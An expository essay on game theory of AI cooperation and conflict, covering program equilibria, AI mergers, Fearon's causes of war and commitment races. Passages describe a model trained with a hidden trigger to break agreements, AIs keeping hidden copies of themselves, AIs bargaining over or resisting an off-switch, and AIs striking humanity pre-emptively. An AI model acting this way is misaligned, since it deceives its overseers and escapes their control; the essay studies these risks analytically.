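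Simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and when *e* is 0.05, each of those simulations starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that this method gives a folk theorem for any number of players. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

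### What conditional commitments can achieve

Programs are only one way to make a commitment that depends on someone else's. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) considers any device that chooses a player's move based on the device the other player has chosen. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and if both do, the lawyers cooperate.

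Their theorem says that for every two-player game with a finite number of moves, there is a set of devices that lets players who meet only once reach every average payoff the folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated game. Either player may also decline to use a device and play the original game.

This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem because the players can toss a coin together. Suppose two parents are fighting over custody of a child, and any agreement has to give the child to one of them. They agree that each will put the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and that the first parent wins if the numbers match and the second wins if they don't. A parent who picks at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does, so the parents don't need a mediator.

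The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both players know the payoffs, each device can identify the other, and neither player can override a device once it is in place. Each pair of devices must also produce a definite result. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid such paradoxes by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the move it produces. They also extend the result to more players, if the other players can coordinate to punish whoever deviates. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to players with private information that they can disclose conditionally.

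Kalai and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such devices in practice. They also note that a game with many possible contracts has many equilibria, and that the parties get nothing unless they sign the same contract.

### Merging instead of trading

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compares AIs to companies in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to pay to negotiate and enforce deals, and they miss some deals because each side hides information. They can also merge, but then the owners have to keep checking that the merged company's managers and employees serve the owners' interests.

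Dai suggests that two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The two AIs would then transfer all their information and property to the third. Other writers call this kind of agreement a "value handshake".

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and each values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. The expected value of war to each AI would be half of √0.8, or about 0.45. A joint successor that gave the two goals equal weight would split the resources evenly, which is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each. If the paperclip AI were stronger, it might hold out for a weight of 0.6 on its own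 goal, and the successor would devote about 69 percent of the resources to paperclips.

The AIs still have to trust the successor. Dai argues that this is easier than trusting each other, because both can inspect the new AI while they build it. An existing AI's code is harder to verify, since the AI could show its rival one program and run another. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about a similar proposal, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which both sides verify a third AI.

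If Dai is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, which would end a multipolar scenario. He is less sure about minds that can rewrite themselves but can't merge. They could all adopt the same combined goal, but they might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. If only two blocs remained, there would be no third party.

### When no ordinary successor suits both sides

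Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) found a problem with his own proposal. Suppose the paperclip AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the staple AI has the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war.

A successor that maximised the sum of a paperclip AI's and a staple AI's utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If paperclips had a 90 percent chance and staples 89 percent, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI could foresee this and would refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a successor that tossed a coin to choose its goal, but an ordinary expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The AIs could instead toss the coin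 before building the successor, but they would then need a way to stop the loser from backing out.

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent confident in its own guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. On its own, each AI would pay to try its guess, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance. Since 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 is less than 2, it would try neither. Both AIs consider that a mistake, so they would rather stay separate.

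Critch later showed that when two parties have different beliefs, an efficient deal requires their successor to give more weight over time to the party whose predictions turn out better, as if they had bet their influence on being right. Suppose they start with equal weights, and one thinks an event has an 80 percent chance while the other says 40 percent. If the event happens, the first party's goals should count twice as much as the second's from then on. Both may willingly accept the deal because each expects to win such bets.

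These results rule out only the simplest kind of merged successor, which has one set of beliefs and fixed weights. Dai concluded that AIs might rationally build a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that the theory of rationality needs to change. He later suggested that AIs would come to use decision procedures that survive merging, just as people already look for procedures that an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself.

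### Can one AI really read another?

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training. Nobody can find a formula for a system's goals by reading those numbers. Critics of Dai's argument compare AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

Dai, who was still defending the idea in 2019, replies that AIs wouldn't need to write their goals as formulas. They would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expects that AIs with more separable values could merge, and so would outcompete AIs whose values are too entangled with the rest of the network. This assumes that having separable values doesn't make an AI much less capable, which may be false.

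Opacity is a more serious problem for proofs than for simulations. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Even ordinary programs can be hard to analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Glass instead has a language model read strategies written in plain English, which avoids the need for proofs but introduces misreadings.

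An agent can simulate a rival's neural network even if nobody understands it, but the rival has to hand over a working copy, and the copy has to behave as the original would. The second condition could fail if a developer trained the model with a hidden trigger, so that it keeps every agreement until it sees a certain phrase or date and then breaks them all. Ordinary testing would probably never include the trigger. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem in theory, because a simulated program receives exactly the same input as the real one and can't tell which it is. A real AI might be able to tell that it was being simulated from the clock, its network connection or the amount of money at stake.

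Building a successor together reduces this risk, since both sides can watch the training and check the data. But the risk remains if one side can plant a trigger that the other can't find. AIs from hostile governments or companies most need a verified successor, and they also have the strongest motives to plant a trigger.

Software can also copy itself, which makes cheating harder to punish. People have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a government for long, but an AI that broke an agreement might survive as a copy on a computer nobody knows about. Merging should make punishment less necessary, because the original parties no longer exist as separate agents. But each side has to be sure that the other has handed over everything and kept no spare copy of itself, which no inspection of the successor's code can establish.

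Recent work weakens the opacity objection more than the others. Duclaux and colleagues study programs with only partial information about each other, such as AIs that can question a rival but not see its internal workings, or that know only that they belong to the same family of models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common. Agents may therefore benefit from evidence well short of proof. Interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a network's internal activity represents, could supply some of it. Machine-checked proofs are more useful for the conventional software around a network, such as the code that transfers assets to a successor, but neither approach would reveal a copy hidden elsewhere.

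Dai also has a general reply to all these objections. Designers can eventually explore a far wider range of minds than evolution did, and some of those minds should be much better than people at coordinating. He expects developers or competition to select for coordination because it is a large competitive advantage. Critics answer that selection can also favour agents that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai says he means only cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. The argument then depends on whether AIs can build such a mechanism before they need it, and nobody has yet demonstrated one between powerful AIs that distrust each other.

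## Why would rational agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Most schemes for reading code and building joint successors assume that each side knows what the other wants and how strong it is. Rivals often don't know this, and each has reasons to keep the other from finding out. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades by asking why states go to war.

### The puzzle of war

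Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives the example of two players bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

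More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*. Both sides prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range has width *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting costs either side anything. The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

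Fearon finds that private information and the inability to commit can each explain why rational states fight when a deal would leave both better off. He considers a third explanation, indivisible stakes, logically possible but less convincing. Some common explanations of war don't address this puzzle. No world government stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they turn down such a deal. Even if each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, a deal could give each the same gain without the loss.

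### Bluffing

Private information is what one party knows about its own strength, likely losses or aims that the others do not. Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which.

| | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **A's chance of winning a war** | 70% | 40% |
| **Value of war to A** | 60 | 30 |
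| **Value of war to B** | 20 | 50 |
| **Shares for A that avoid war** | 60 to 80 | 30 to 50 |

A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If A demands 50, B accepts whether it is weak or strong. If A demands 80, a weak B accepts, because the remaining 20 is all it could expect from fighting. A strong B fights, and A ends up with 30 on average. Any demand between 50 and 80 is worse for A than demanding 80, since a strong B would still reject it and a weak B would have accepted 80.

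Let *q* be the probability that B is weak. Demanding 80 is worth 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 50*q* to A, which is more than 50 whenever *q* is above 0.4. If *q* is 0.6, A expects 60 from the gamble, and war follows 40 percent of the time. Neither side has made an error, but if war does come, a split of 40 for A and 60 for B would have given each of them 10 more than fighting.

A is more cautious when war would cost it more. If fighting cost A 40 instead of 10, it would gamble only when *q* was above 0.625. Fearon proves that in a broad class of such games, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own costs are low enough.

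A can't learn whether B is strong by asking. If A lowered its demand to 50 whenever B said yes, a weak B would gain 30 by saying yes, so it would give the same answer as a strong B. In Fearon's model, talk that carries no penalty changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A doesn't choose its demand at random.

B can make its claim more believable by doing something a weak B wouldn't dare, such as mobilising its army. But the most convincing actions often make war more likely, so signalling can increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

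Fearon finds both problems in history. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering" three days earlier. Before the 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan for winning would have helped Russia stop it.

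Greater intelligence might still prevent some wars. Rational leaders who see an opponent stand firm should sometimes lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way, and he suggested that disagreements about strength may come more from limited reasoning than from secrets. Better reasoners should have fewer such disagreements, though they would still have a motive to bluff.

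### Deals that one side would break

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight, if one of them would later have a reason to break any deal they made. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated play does not help here, because the one who is killed can't retaliate in a later round.

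States are in a similar position when attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose the prize is again 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, but whoever strikes first wins 65 percent of the time. Each side can expect 65 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 55 to keep the peace. Together they need 110, which is more than the prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

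Changes in relative power create a more common problem. Suppose two powers divide a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. Each side loses 10 in a war, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. The declining power has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance next year.

If the declining power attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, war next year will be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so the rising power can demand all of next year's prize. Even if the rising power gives up all of this year's prize, the declining power gets only 100, so it attacks.

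Both powers would have preferred to split each year's prize 70 to 30, giving the declining power 140 and the rising power 60, each 10 more than it can expect from war. But next year the rising power would have no reason to hand over 70. A smaller shift in power would be less dangerous. If the declining power could still win half the time next year, it could count on 40 then, and the rising power could offer it enough this year to make waiting worthwhile.

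In this example, Fearon says, the declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears being attacked. He thinks this kind of fear helped make German leaders willing to risk war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European states did when they let their rivals take territory as compensation.

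The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to a conflict between humanity and AIs with roughly human-level power and goals of their own. He expects large power shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. Humanity could not rely on a bargain made today if the AIs would soon be strong enough to renegotiate it. Humanity might therefore attack while it still could, or the AIs might foresee this and attack first. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so he considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous.

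Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch will be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that humans allow to improve itself will be stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue. Fearon gives slightly more reason for hope. He finds that disputes over strategic territory lead to war only when the sides can't transfer the territory in small enough pieces. An AI might receive extra computing power in small steps, each too small to be worth a war, but an off-switch is harder to divide.

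Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two may analyse evidence differently. The last reason is weaker for ideally rational agents. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he would count such a disagreement as a failure of reasoning.

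The problem of shifting power applies equally to two AIs, or to the states that own them, if one is improving faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

### Prizes that nobody can split

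Two sides may also fight over something that only one of them can have, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually pay each other or make concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts. States don't always use such methods. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns as king. Fearon suspects that domestic politics usually stops states from making such deals.

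A lottery also requires commitment, because the side that loses the draw for a holy site can still fight, and will if fighting is worth more to it than giving up the site.

### A longer list

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) asks whether very capable AIs would avoid such wars. It defines conflict as costly when every party would have preferred some other available outcome. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of that work, Clifton extends Fearon's list to six causes. He believes this list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible edge cases.

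| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A gambles that B is weak |
| No way to commit to a deal | A rising power can't promise to share next year's prize |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomise | Two factions claim a holy site and can't hold a lottery |
| Playing a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Both hunters go for hare |
| Wrong guesses about what the other will do | Both drivers go straight, each expecting the other to swerve |
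| Fear that the other side punishes cooperators | A player submits a program that always defects because it expects its rival to punish FairBot |

Clifton considers the fourth cause unlikely among rational agents and the sixth implausible. Fearon did not need the fifth, because he assumed that states would settle on an efficient equilibrium if one existed. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

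To argue that the list is complete, he starts with games in which everyone knows the payoffs. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that these games always have an efficient equilibrium if the players can make conditional commitments and randomise jointly. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the players must be unable to commit or unable to randomise jointly. If they don't know all the payoffs, undisclosed private information is another possible reason. If the players fight even though an efficient equilibrium exists, they have either settled on a wasteful one or are not in equilibrium at all, which are the last two causes on the list.

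The outline of this argument is hard to fault because it mostly divides cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a good equilibrium exists and whether the agents play it. But it is easy to make a list complete when the categories are this broad. For example, agents count as unable to commit if they lack anything the theorem requires them to have. The list shows where to look for causes of conflict, but not how common each one will be.

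Clifton is also inconsistent about indivisible prizes. He says in a footnote that a war over one isn't costly in his sense, since neither side would have preferred any other available outcome, but his appendix lists such prizes as a cause of costly conflict. The difference seems to depend on whether a lottery that the parties can't hold counts as an available outcome.

The list doesn't cover parties that aren't single rational agents. Fearon also sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he considers them very important in practice. An AI that faithfully served such a leader might fight those wars.

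### What advanced AIs could do about it

An AI might be able to prove claims about itself that a human general could only assert. Clifton suggests that AIs could make copies of themselves and let rivals inspect the copies until the rivals were satisfied. In the example above, a strong B could then prove its strength, and A would have no reason to demand 80.

When parties can prove how strong they are, sometimes that alone is enough to make everyone's strength known. The strongest reveal themselves because this makes weaker rivals give way. Everyone then knows that those still silent aren't the strongest, so the next strongest have nothing to gain from hiding, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker party in turn. Economists call this unravelling. If it works, A can safely treat a silent B as weak.

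Unravelling can fail if proof of strength also exposes a weakness. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), one country doesn't know whether another is strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing its army would learn where the weak point is, and the first country could then launch a sneak attack there. Without inspectors, the first country would have to guess, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So if the second country is strong, it keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, the two go to war, even though the second country could have proved its strength.

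DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each player chooses a device that reveals its private information only to players whose devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed deal. Anyone who chooses a different device learns nothing and gets punished. The second country could agree to reveal information about its army on the condition that its rival had bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

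A folk theorem shows that when players can commit and verifiably disclose their private information, every efficient outcome can occur in equilibrium. Earlier theorems, for players who could commit but not verify each other's information, allowed only deals that gave nobody a reason to lie, and in some bargaining problems no efficient deal meets that condition. Verified disclosure removes the restriction because a weak player can no longer pass for a strong one.

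Disclosure also makes lotteries more useful. Once A knows that B is strong, they can agree to a draw that A wins 40 percent of the time. This gives each side the same chance of the prize as a war would, without the loss of 10.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe how to build such devices by extending Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates immediately. Their version also sometimes discloses immediately, so a cheat can profit slightly. Cheating gains at most about 11 percent of the highest payoff in the game if the chance of immediate cooperation is 5 percent, and about 2 percent if the chance is 1 percent. They also suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed computing environment, where the copies can read each other's full code but report only what the agents' devices have agreed to share. Both sides would still have to trust this environment,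 including its safeguard of deleting its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

AIs that can make strong commitments could also handle shifts in power. A rising AI could bind itself to stop growing, or to compensate its rival for the bargaining power the rival was about to lose. Goldstein proposes that humans cap improvements in AI capabilities, which would prevent the shift without requiring anyone to trust the AIs' promises.

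### Why these remedies might come too late

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard, since neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet it. They doubt that neural networks trained by separate developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code. Access to code also doesn't guarantee honesty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

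More advanced AIs might overcome these problems, but Clifton gives reasons to think they wouldn't do so in time. An AI that is opaque to its rivals might know how to build a more transparent successor, but the work could be slow and difficult. If the AI stops to do this while a rival keeps growing stronger, it may fall dangerously far behind. Two AIs in this position face another multipolar trap, since both would be safer if both were transparent, but it is too risky for either to go first. If AI abilities are also growing fastest at that stage, shifts in power would be most likely to cause a war then.

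AI systems may also become able to start a destructive war before they are able to prevent one. An early AI could be able to launch crippling attacks but unable to inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. It would then be little better than people at solving these problems. Clifton presents this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is.

Other obstacles might never go away. A complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that the only way to find out is to run computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in various situations. Rivals might also be unable to verify that the private information it disclosed was real.

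Finally, a partial improvement in credibility could make things worse, because threats depend on credibility as much as promises do. Suppose an extortionist can threaten to do 50 of damage unless a victim pays 20, and carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist 10. If nobody believes such threats, the extortionist has no reason to make them. If it can bind itself to follow through, and half of all victims are convinced and pay, each threat earns it 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. It therefore makes as many threats as it can and carries out half of them, each time destroying 60 in total (the victim's 50 and its own 10). If every victim were convinced and paid, the threats would destroy nothing, although the victims would still be poorer.

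In this example, the destruction is greatest when credibility is partial. Clifton says that some game-theoretic modelling at his organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports the idea that more credible commitments can increase the total losses from conflict. The modelling is internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how general the result is. Even perfect credibility would not help two AIs that had already bound themselves to incompatible demands.

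## What if agents agree to cooperate but not on how to divide the gains?

The conditional commitments that let two AIs escape the Prisoner's Dilemma can support unequal deals as well as equal ones, and each AI will prefer a deal that favours itself.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, which nature poses, from bargaining problems, which other AIs pose. More capable AIs should be better at reaching an outcome they all want. But he sees no guarantee that they will also be better at agreeing when they want different outcomes, since a more capable negotiator may face a more capable opponent.

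Disputes over how to divide the gains can arise even without private information. Two AIs that know each other's strength and goals exactly can still end up in a damaging conflict if each commits to a demand before seeing the other's.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation.

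When two such agents play Chicken, each wants to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. Each also wants to commit first when they divide a pie. If A commits to taking 90 percent and B learns this before committing to anything, B can have 10 percent or nothing, so B accepts 10. If B had made the same commitment first, A would have accepted 10.

Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If A can predict B's commitment by studying B's code, that commitment can influence A before the two meet. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about its rivals, or even thinks hard about them. Transparency can make this worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that AIs that can read each other's code might find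 aggressive commitments more attractive, because such commitments would be more credible.

The danger is that both sides commit to incompatible demands at once. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two conflict, but a rival that foresaw the clause could exploit it by demanding more.

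Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligent agents that foresee this problem may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. They would do better collectively if they all waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI, unlike a person, could bind itself to lifelong revenge by altering its code, and that its threats would be easier to believe. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet anyone who would exploit a reputation for weakness. And people do make brutal threats where no authority restrains them.

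A third objection is that an AI that fell for the argument "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for so many similar arguments that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

One reader of the post suggested that drivers wear blindfolds. Throwing out the steering wheel only works if the other driver can see it, so a blindfolded driver gives the other no reason to do it. But two blindfolded drivers still have to decide whether to swerve without knowing what the other will do.

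### Two standards of fairness

AIs could try to avoid the race by committing only to fair demands. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard in bargaining theory. The first is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second is the efficient deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

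Suppose a deal gives A a payoff of *x* and B a payoff of *y*, and both get nothing if talks fail. B can get 10 as long as A gets no more than 5. Above 5, each extra unit for A reduces B's payoff by two, so *y* = 20 − 2*x*.

The product *xy* rises until A gets 5, where it reaches 50. Beyond that point it equals *x*(20 − 2*x*), which falls (it is 48 when *x* is 6), so the Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10. Each side could get at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts. Setting *x* = 20 − 2*x* yields *x* = 20/3, or about 6.7 each.

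Each standard has some merit. If no deal could give A more than 5, (5, 10) would be the best deal by both standards. Suppose deals giving A more than 5 then become possible. By the Nash standard, (5, 10) is still available and still the best, so the agents should keep it. By the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, A should get more because A's prospects have improved.

If each AI commits to the standard that favours it, A demands 6.7 and B demands 10. No outcome satisfies both demands, so they get nothing.

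Neither AI needs to have made a mistake. A can be sure of 5 by adopting the Nash standard. If it insists on 6.7, it gets 6.7 if B has also adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and nothing otherwise. Insisting is therefore better on average if A thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to have adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky. B can be sure of 6.7 by adopting Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it does better on average by insisting on 10 if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to have adopted the Nash standard. If each is 80 percent confident that the other shares its standard, both will insist.

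### Refusing unfair offers at random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares, thinks only foolish agents get into commitment races. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 units and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder that cares only about consequences accepts any positive amount, so the proposer can keep nearly everything.

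Yudkowsky's responder considers an even split of 10 fair and accepts worse offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, the amount it would get from an even split. If the proposer demands 9, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to a demand in advance doesn't help the proposer, because the responder accepts that demand with the same probability either way.

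This wastes much less than refusing every unfair offer, which matters when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose A proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and B thinks A deserves only 5. B accepts slightly less than 75 percent of the time, so each side averages about 5. They lose about a quarter of the deal's value, rather than all of it as they would if B always refused.

The policy discourages greed only if the proposer adjusts its demand in response, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can rely on this. The responder refuses to let its own policy depend on the proposer's demand, because an agent that adapts can be exploited, and the proposer may reason the same way. It may have committed to keeping 6 because it expected most responders to accept 4. The commitment turns out badly for both agents when the proposer meets Yudkowsky's responder, but it may have been the best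 choice given what the proposer believed earlier.

The policy would also work if virtually all capable agents adopted it and agreed on what was fair. That would require their reasoning to converge, and DiGiovanni doubts this too. He still expects aggressive demands to be less common than fair ones, because more agents will accept a fair demand.

Critics add that the proposer can in turn punish responders whose idea of fairness is too far from its own, which gives them a reason to change theirs. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents won't behave in a way that rewards opponents for trying to outsmart them. The critics think this is possible but see no reason to expect most superintelligences to share this principle.

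### Conceding step by step

Yudkowsky has also suggested that each side list a series of concessions. Each list starts with the outcome that side considers fair, such as (100, 100), where the first number is its own payoff. The side then offers (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on, which are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. The two sides settle where their lists meet.

In the example above, A starts from (6.7, 6.7) and B from (5, 10). If each concession lowers the conceding side's payoff by twice as much as the other side's, as in Yudkowsky's numbers, they meet at about (2.2, 4.4), which is better than nothing but much worse than either fair deal. If each concession lowers the other side's payoff by only a tenth as much as the conceding side's, they meet at about (4.6, 6.5).

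The small loss to the other side removes the incentive to exaggerate. If A opened by demanding 8 instead of 6.7, the second version would lead to about (4.4, 3.6). B would be much worse off, but A would be slightly worse off too.

DiGiovanni agrees that this works once both sides have accepted the procedure, but one side may refuse to accept it. He imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. If Clippy accepted the procedure, Friendly would know that the worst conflict had been ruled out and might demand more, so Clippy refuses.

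Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder than checking what Friendly actually does.

### Is there any hurry?

A commitment race depends on pressure to commit early. A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI (artificial superintelligence) can easily solve*, disputes that this pressure exists. The post mainly concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other by running simulations. Each can think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then simulate the other.

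In thought experiments, an agent as simple as a rock can win by making its demand before anyone else has thought about it. According to the post, such agents would probably have no real bargaining power. Either they are as stupid as actual rocks, or something more intelligent made them, in which case others will bargain with the maker.

The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when demands overlap. Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remainder. Each side also destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 percent, each ends up with 47 percent, the solution to *s* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *s*), where *s* is each side's final share.

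Without the extra half-point penalty, an agent would lose nothing by making a bold demand. If it demanded 70 percent, it would get 70 from a rival that asked for only 30. Against a rival that asked for 51, it would still get 49, the most it could have got with any demand.

This scheme works well only for small overlaps. If both sides demand 60 percent, as in DiGiovanni's example, the same calculation gives each 20 percent. If both demand two-thirds, each gets nothing. The author expects superintelligences to predict each other well enough to keep the overlap small.

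The author became less confident within days, and on 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately while deciding what to commit to. On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, giving way to any rival that had committed itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage rivals that don't know about it. But if agents reason like this, making a demand blindly and refusing to back down may be a winning strategy after all. The author still thought the scheme could stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

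One commenter offered a different defence, that an agent who refuses a rock's demand is punishing whoever decided to turn into a rock. If many agents try this trick, others will become suspicious of all rocks and refuse them, and the trick will stop working. The author thought this argument might be better than the original. The argument requires agents to anticipate, at least roughly, how others will respond before they decide to become rocks.

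AIs on the same planet would also find it harder to stay ignorant of each other. Distant civilisations can choose when to simulate one another, but rival companies' AIs may already know a lot about each other by the time they negotiate.

### Sticking to what an earlier self would have chosen

Another proposal is to make AIs updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. It doesn't need to rush into a commitment, because it can later ask what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. An AI that favoured the Nash solution only because it had never considered any other could then change its mind.

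DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that are simply careless. But it works only if the AI can decide this way at the critical moment and convince others that it does, and he considers both big assumptions.

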